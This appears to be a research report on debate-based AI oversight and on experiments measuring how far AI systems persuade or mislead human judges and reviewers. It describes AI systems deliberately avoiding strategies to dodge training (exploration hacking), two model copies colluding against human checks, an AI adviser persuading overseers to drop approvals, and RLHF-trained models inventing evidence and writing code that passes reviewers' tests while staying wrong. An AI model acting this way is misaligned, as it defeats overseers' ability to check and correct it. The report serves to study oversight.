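Suppose Alice claims that a very large number $N$ is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of $N$. Bob can run a standard test that quickly shows $N$ is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. He then knows that at least one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false, but finding it would mean factoring $N$, which nobody knows how to do for numbers this large with today's computers. If the rules require him to name a false range, he can only guess. Alice may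 not know which range is false either.

In this example Bob could show the judge his test. His doubt is harder to defend when it comes from long experience that he can't set out in steps. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find the flaw, the judge will accept false claims. But distrusting every argument too long to check would lead the judge to reject true claims that need long arguments.

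### Three technical replies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debate protocols that reduce the computing power the honest side needs. The protocols are doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs much less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat the debate as a game that each side tries to win, and show that the side with the correct answer can achieve the higher probability of winning even with limited computation. The protocols also allow for steps that involve chance, which helps with the problem of forecasts.

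The guarantee holds only if some feasible step-by-step procedure, with human judgement at certain steps, would settle the question. The debaters then argue about the steps of that procedure, so Alice can't invent a million ranges of her own. If an expert knows the answer only by trained intuition, and nobody can turn that knowledge into steps, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025), let the arguer choose how to break down the claim but change the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. He no longer has to name the false one, so he can say that something is probably wrong without knowing where.

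This protocol requires stability: small changes in the probabilities must not change the overall answer. An argument that depends on all of 100 independent steps being true fails this condition. If each step is 99% likely, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37%, but at 99.9% it is about 90%, and Bob may be unable to tell these cases apart. An argument that depends on only most of its 100 steps being true would hardly be affected. According to UK AISI, the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question, which protects the overseer from a false answer but leaves her to decide without one.

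Even if the honest side can win, a person may not have time to read the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Suppose Alice writes down the result of each of about a million elementary logical operations in a calculation, and Bob points to a result that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads about 20 bits for Bob's pointer and 3 more for that result and its two inputs. In general, a calculation of $s$ operations needs at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the problem's length.

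This saves a lot of reading time, but the result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Bob also has to find the faulty operation, which he can't do when the argument is obfuscated. A person reading about approvals has to weigh sentences, which may take far more effort than looking up 23 bits.

### Judges with predictable blind spots

If a judge's errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many rounds of training. Systematic errors don't, and a debater can learn to win through them instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined 196 decisions in which one debater used a biased argument, and found that human judges sided with that debater in 62% of them. The AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also erred in a predictable direction, mostly by accepting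 wrong answers.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that judges' systematic errors can let the dishonest side win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial how well judges do on the worst claims a debater can steer them to.

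The worst case matters so much because a dishonest debater needs only one claim that the judge gets wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that she is wrong about only 1% of small claims, and the debater can steer the dispute to any one of 1,000 of them. If her errors are scattered at random, the chance that she is wrong about at least one of those claims is over 99.9%.

Suppose three judges vote, each with a 1% error rate but unrelated blind spots. The majority is wrong about only three claims in 10,000, and the chance that the debater has a wrongly judged claim to use falls to about 26%. With five such judges, it is about 1%. But if the judges all have the same blind spots, adding more of them doesn't lower the chance.

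The five engineers are probably worth fewer than five independent judges, since they share an employer, a profession and a deadline. Replacing two of them with a security auditor and someone from outside the company might help more than adding five colleagues. Even a varied human jury shares some biases, so the 1% figure is optimistic. It is also unclear whether jurors should talk before they vote. When Carro and colleagues tried panels of AI judges, discussion improved accuracy in varied panels of seven but not in uniform ones.

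### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one that UK AISI sketched concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each run. The company trains it through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument needs at least five things to be true:

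1. Training brings both debaters close to their best play. A system could prevent this by never trying certain strategies, such as good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about, so that training can't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking.
2. Obfuscated arguments don't win, which for the prover-estimator protocol means that the questions are stable.
3. The people who judge the smallest claims, or the models that imitate them, make few systematic errors.
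4. A debate that covered every possible argument and counterargument would reach the truth.
5. The stakes are low, so that a few errors can't cause a disaster and errors in separate runs can't build on one another.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case on this basis yet. They have ideas for ruling out exploration hacking but no reliable method, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers some early support. It found that debate training with AI judges made models less likely to earn reward without solving the task.

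According to the sketch, a version of the system that only advises the company's researchers also needs a separate argument. One danger it lists for this version is that the adviser might persuade the researchers to expand what it can do, which is the memo's aim.

### Questions of value

The sketch leaves out questions that depend on value judgements, though part of the theory applies to them. Suppose the engineers must decide whether saving 2,000 hours of work a year is worth one extra serious outage per decade. Debaters can expose a false figure for the hours or the outages. They can also show an engineer that a principle she relies on has consequences she would reject.

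But this dispute eventually narrows to how bad an outage is compared with lost working time, which the judge cannot test. In the theorem, her rule defines the right answer. Debate could at most lead her to the view she would hold after hearing every argument and counterargument, and that view could still be wrong. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggest testing this on topics where people's unaided answers show a known bias, to see whether longer debates reduce the bias.

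### Two copies with the same interest

Irving and colleagues favour using the same model for both sides, because a debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent can't refute. But if both copies would gain from fewer human checks, the copy defending the approvals may prefer to lose. The company would then be like the buyer whose two suppliers both want her to buy something.

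Rewarding each copy for winning should help, since a copy that exposes the other's lie gets more reward. Exploration hacking could stop this from working, because copies that never expose each other never receive the reward for doing so. They may not need to communicate, since the same model is likely to make the same choice in both roles. UK AISI suggests training Bob further against an Alice who has stopped learning. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she hadn't been avoiding better strategies. A model from another developer might have less reason to cooperate, but it might also be a weaker debater.

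The second copy can still be useful, because the engineers can check any mistake it points out. If it finds nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the memo is sound, because the copy may not have tried to find mistakes.

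## Experiments on how far AI moves people

Debate theory covers what a judge could learn if an opponent answered every claim, but the five engineers have only one memo. Only experiments can show how far a single persuasive arguer moves real people. In most of these experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement, chat with an AI system that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They registered their plan for each experiment before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

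### AI against skilled human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system. Software assigned the partner at random, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much further people moved than the control group did. The researchers used several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told the models to rely on facts and evidence.

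The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours each on research, and earned bonuses that rose with their success. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 online workers. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers.

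| Human persuaders | How many | Average shift they caused | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI systems shifted people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The researchers also estimated the ability of each debater and online worker separately, allowing for luck, and none of the 275 matched the AI average.

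Knowing the subject may help a little. The AI systems led human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand, and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The engineers know far more about their own computers than most people know about housing policy, so they may resist persuasion better than the participants did. But the comparison gives no reason to think that knowledge removes the AI systems' advantage.

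People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured an action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude's effect was clearly larger, but the ratio of roughly three to one is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus just received is also a very different decision from approving a change to a company's safety procedures.

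### Speed, length and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. They became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance. Measured against the AI systems in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's figure of 4.6 pools the AI systems from three experiments.)

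Limiting the AI to shorter, slower replies worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held some of the AI systems to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

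This result matters most to an overseer because it suggests that the AI systems won by supplying more information, not by using rhetoric that people can't match. The restricted systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted ones. Participants who talked to the restricted systems rated the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower, but rated how well their partner understood them only about 7 points lower. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

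That account is probably incomplete. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of more time to think of objections. The coached debaters also made far fewer claims than the restricted AI. Their 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims, which implies they went from about three to between four and five. If the number of claims were all that mattered, an AI making 12 should still have beaten them, so perhaps the debaters chose their points better.

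*Just the Facts* (2026) separates some of these factors, in conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. Dropping the instruction to persuade, while letting the AI present relevant facts and counterarguments, made no detectable difference either. But when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell 7.2 points less.

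The brevity result is fairly consistent with the experiment with the debaters. In that experiment, the AI lost about 4 points when its claims were cut by two thirds. If equal proportional cuts have about the same effect, cutting a third of the claims would lead to a loss of around 1.5 points, which *Just the Facts* could easily have missed. Even the brief AI made nearly 18 claims per conversation. An AI system can apparently use far fewer words and stay almost as persuasive, so a length limit would have to be tight to make an overseer's job easier.

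A competing explanation, that AI persuades people by sounding more confident, has weaker support. In the chats from Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude used more absolute words such as "completely" and "definitely" than the human persuaders did, and people tended to follow persuaders who used more of them. But in the experiments with debaters, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

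The amount of information is a problem for the engineers partly because it looks like a strength. A memo with 40 relevant facts is more useful than one with five if somebody can check them. But an engineer may need an hour to verify a fact that the system can add in less than a second.

### More claims and more errors

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest persuasion study, reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers used an AI system to fact-check 466,769 claims, too many to check by hand, and it rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

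A model told to present facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. This instruction beat seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, but training made more difference than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

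The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers asked for facts and evidence, the models made more claims, and a larger share of them were wrong. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 points in one experiment and 10 in another.

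One of the training methods resembles something the author of the memo could do. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone, had the first model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive, but cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training the same open models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasiveness.

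The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. By these figures, someone talking to the most persuasive version would hear between six and seven false claims instead of about one, but also about three times as many true ones, so it isn't obvious that they would leave worse informed.

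The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and became no more persuasive. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones.

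This is mildly encouraging for overseers, because a system that has to be accurate may still be able to make a good case. It also means overseers can't rely on false claims seeming weak.

### Right answers and wrong ones

Unlike those political questions, the quiz by Liu and colleagues had an answer key. They repeated it with a second model, DeepSeek v3. The last column of the table uses the formula given earlier for Claude to calculate how often each adviser would have to argue for the right answer before listening to it made people more accurate on average.

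| Adviser | Accuracy with no adviser | When it argued for the right answer | When it argued for the wrong answer | Share of right advice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |

For both AI systems, bad advice lowered people's accuracy more than good advice raised it. This is partly because people who already get 70% to 75% of the answers right can gain at most 30 points from good advice but can lose far more from bad advice. The DeepSeek quiz had questions about finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasting questions, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

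The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders avoids both problems, since both argued about the same questions with people of similar ability. Claude's advantage over the humans was larger when arguing for wrong answers. People were 4.4 points more accurate with Claude than with a human when the persuader argued for the right answer, and 7.3 points less accurate when the persuader argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek showed the same tendency on the question types it shared with the humans. It was no better than they were at leading people to right answers, but it led people to 35% of the wrong answers it argued for, compared with 28% for the humans.

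People chose the human persuader's answer about 2.1 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. For Claude the ratio was about 1.8, so being persuaded by Claude was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right than being persuaded by a person. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that Claude's greater skill at arguing helped it more when it was wrong than when it was right, which should concern overseers.

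People got better at resisting Claude as they answered more questions. At first, they took its advice about 13 percentage points more often than they took the human persuaders' advice, but that lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. The whole decline came from Claude's bad advice. People followed it to wrong answers 1.6 points less often with each question but remained about as willing to follow it to right answers, as an overseer would want.

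The learning seems to have depended on recognizing when the AI was wrong. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People took Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before that experience and 60.5% afterwards. Similar experiences with human persuaders made no significant difference. These experiences weren't randomly assigned, so some of the drop may reflect what sort of person resists Claude.

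Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions where people had some idea of the truth, so they had a chance to notice that it was unreliable. Engineers overseeing an AI may not get that chance. If the system were wrong only about its own supervision, they would have no other errors to warn them.

### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's first opinion.

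Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI system has no real opinions, or that its position was built into it by somebody. There is little point in arguing with something that will never change its position. But arguing also protects the person doing it, because someone trying to answer a claim is more likely to notice what is wrong with it.

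Other experiments differ on how much it matters whether people believe they are dealing with an AI. The belief made little difference in the conversations about conspiracy theories described earlier, though PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* adds that people who thought they were talking to an AI wrote slightly simpler and less varied replies. According to Stanford University (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to messages opposing their views when told that an AI had written them. Participants thought the AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. None of these results suggests that knowing the author is an AI makes people more careful.

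Knowing that the author has an agenda might make people harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less if they saw it as politically biased. The engineers know that the memo's author benefits from a yes, so they have a similar reason to resist. But resistance can also keep people from accepting a correct argument. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus view among academic economists, so the people who resisted it were mostly holding on to a mistake.

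The engineers could question the system about its memo, but that might make the system more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI system moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message from the same model. But people need to ask questions to find the flaws in an argument. If the five wrote down their objections before raising any with the system, they would at least have done some of the arguing themselves.

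### How long the effect lasts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion on voters during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. People who favoured the other candidate moved roughly two to four points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate, and people who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved. These shifts are much smaller than those on policy proposals, probably because most voters had made up their minds about the candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so such a warning doesn't prevent the effect.

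About a third of the shift remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments. In the 2025 *Science* study of policy opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o.

Most of the persuasive effect disappears over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

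The fading of persuasion would help the engineers only if they reconsidered their decision. They have a week to decide, so persuasion that lasts a month is enough to get a signature. The approvals would then stay switched off after the argument had lost its effect on everybody, just as Save the Children kept the first donations. A rule that permission expires after several months unless somebody renews it would make use of the fading, provided the system doesn't write another memo in time for the renewal.

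### Reasons for doubt

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems can persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will change much outside them. Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The savings for a campaign are also modest. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

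These are good reasons to be calm about elections, but they apply poorly to overseers. The system doesn't have to compete for the engineers' attention, because reading its memo is part of their job. It needs to reach only five people, so the cost per person hardly matters. Settled views would protect the engineers better, if they have any. An engineer who has spent years insisting on human approval may be as hard to move as a committed voter, but most people are undecided about a question that nobody at the company had considered before this week.

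In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but not on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality.

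Newer models would probably do better, so the model's age may explain most of the difference from the 2026 persuasion experiments. The format could matter too. In an Oxford-style debate, an opponent can answer the AI's claims, whereas in the persuasion experiments the AI spoke unopposed to one listener who often knew little about the subject. If opposition limited the model to a draw, that would support using debate as a safeguard. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell, and the raters weren't looking for a correct answer. Their own views tended to move toward whichever side they thought had won, human or AI.

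Nearly all these experiments used strangers who were paid to take part at a computer. Most gave opinions on questions without a correct answer, and none was responsible for the consequences. A participant who moved 13 points on rail policy didn't have to justify the change to a colleague or carry out the policy. Responsibility might make overseers more careful, and they also have resources that participants lacked. The engineers can look things up, ask each other and wait a day before deciding, whereas Liu and colleagues banned web searches during the quiz.

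But some differences make the overseer's position worse. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders had no relationship with the people they talked to, and that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective. The engineers have worked with this system for months, and it has usually been right. They also read its reports every day, while the longest experiments here involved a handful of conversations. Nobody has tested whether many small shifts from the same source add up.

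A shift in opinion also has to cross a threshold before it changes a decision. Suppose an engineer will approve the change only once she is 90% sure that it is safe. A push of 13 points changes her vote if she starts at 80%, but not if she starts at 40%. So the same memo could change the decision of one group of overseers and not that of another, and the company can't tell from the average shifts in these experiments which group it has.

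## Studies of people checking the work of a single AI

Studies of people checking an AI system's work, unlike most persuasion experiments, use questions with known solutions, so researchers can count the wrong answers people accept. These wrong answers are usually the AI's own mistakes, whereas in the quiz by Liu and colleagues and in standard consultancies, the experimenters told the AI which side to argue.

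### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common method of training a model on human ratings. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show clearly that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

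"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" describes experiments with small open models trained on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words, and argued for its choice. Reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide. In the programming task, the model wrote Python code. Reviewers studying computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. Reviewers earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

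For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One predicted users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' replies. The other predicted people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest known tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers rely on a few simple tests.

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but reviewers approved their answers more often and made more mistakes.

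| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.)

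The programming row is the most worrying for an overseer. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, while the share of correct programs stayed about the same, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. In the middle row, reviewers ended up wrong more than half the time. Their mistakes rose far more than their approvals did, which implies that they also rejected more correct answers than before.

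The code reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer typically wrote. In one example, reviewers quickly found the fault in a program by the original model that passed 58% of the full set of tests. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 27% of the full set, but it passed every test the reviewers tried. The trained model's code was also harder to read and had fewer of the careless errors that reviewers look for first.

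On the reading task, the original model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end. The trained model argued more consistently. It also invented evidence that people found more believable, including statistics that one reviewer cited as a reason for agreeing.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. So the cause seems to be rewarding answers for looking right rather than being right, and not how RLHF adjusts a model. If the company trained the AI that wrote the memo on its own engineers' approval, the memo's remaining errors are likely to be the kind those engineers miss.

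These models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The reviewers had minutes, while the five engineers have a week, and with more time they would surely have caught some of the errors. Wen and colleagues note that they didn't test reviewers of differing ability and that they asked only for a verdict of right or wrong, so more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

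### Later evidence about approval

Later research supports the general mechanism, though much of it concerns flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tend to prefer answers that match what the user already believes, and that training on these preferences sometimes leads models to agree with users at the expense of truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. Users can notice flattery that extreme, but they have little sign that a program is wrong when it passes every test they think of.

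The developer's own checks may miss the problem too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes research on a much larger model whose reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader in 27% of training episodes. Standard audits still rated the model's overall alignment no worse than at the start. This evidence concerns the model's reasoning and doesn't show that people accepted more of its mistakes.

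Wen and colleagues also tried an alternative to reading the model's arguments: a probe, which is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF models. A detector that catches deception that was trained deliberately may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing without anyone intending it.

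### Help with checking

Reviewers who know an AI system is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of helping people check such a system. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

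In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after questioning GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. About half also received GPT-4's list of things to look up. For a sentence in Lojban, the list included the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the possible translations. Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer.

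| Experiment | How people answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Own guess | 55% |
| First | After questioning the AI | 69% |
| First | After reading both arguments and questioning the AI | 73% |
| Second | Online research alone | 73% |
| Second | AI's answer, then research | 74% |
| Second | AI's answer and suggested questions, then research | 73% |

No group did better than the AI's own 75%. Somebody who accepted every answer without reading it would also have scored 75%, but with a false acceptance rate of 100%. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which similarly found that when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

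Overall accuracy doesn't show how people did when the AI was wrong, which is what an overseer most needs to know. In the first experiment, each person saw one question that the AI had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it beforehand. People reached the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found 20 in which the AI had supported the right answer this time. Another 12 were due to things like lucky guesses and mistakes in entering the answer. In the remaining 40, roughly one in five of the 192 cases, people exposed the wrong answer by questioning the AI. They either caught it contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from what it told them.

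Reading arguments for both answers did not clearly improve overall accuracy, since the difference between 69% and 73% could be due to chance. It did help when the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because they trusted a mostly reliable AI less. An overseer who fears a wrong approval more than a wrong refusal might accept less accurate probabilities in return for better judgments when the AI is wrong.

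The suggested questions didn't help and may have done harm. Among the first 67 freelancers, those who received them scored 72%, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. One likely reason the questions didn't help is that many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would steer a non-expert usefully. GPT-4 wasn't trying to protect its answers, but if the memo's author suggested what the engineers should investigate, it would have a reason to leave out the most damaging question.

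Online research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong and even when money was at stake. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the argument. An engineer could make the same mistake by confirming the memo's count of refused requests and then becoming more confident about dropping the approvals.

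Only ten people never saw an AI answer, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign them at random. But the best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer first pulled everyone towards the AI's score, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. That would be a reason for the company to have somebody examine the question before reading the memo.

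Recchia and colleagues describe an implicit consultancy effect, in which people who know or can predict an AI's answer are biased before they start checking it. In their example, an evaluator judging whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true may already lean towards yes, because the model is usually right and the evaluator's employer would like good news.

### Consultants who pushed back

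The participants in these experiments were mostly working outside their own fields. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of professionals doing something closer to their normal work. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues recorded 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the model's replies when consultants tried to check its recommendations.

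GPT-4's replies escalated as the consultant kept challenging it. It first responded with more statistics and analysis supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be open about its work, but kept the conclusion. Under further challenge it used a wider range of rhetoric, combining claims to credibility with logical argument and attempts to build rapport. Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

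The transcripts are good evidence for this sequence because the researchers could see every reply, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone was wrongly convinced. To show that, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong, what each consultant believed before and after the exchange, and what similar consultants decided without it. Walsh does not report what share of wrong recommendations the consultants accepted. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, is more cautious and claims only that a flood of unrequested data "could overwhelm" users into overriding their own judgement.

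Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer and suggests that a business student might also defend a recommendation that a professor challenged. This objection is fair, because a consultant who asks for justification should expect more figures in reply, and sometimes the model would have been right to hold its position. Downes also points out that the GPT-4 in the study dates from 2023, so newer models may respond differently.

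Accounts of the study's size also differ. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Perhaps the 72 reported elsewhere were those who tried to validate the model's output.

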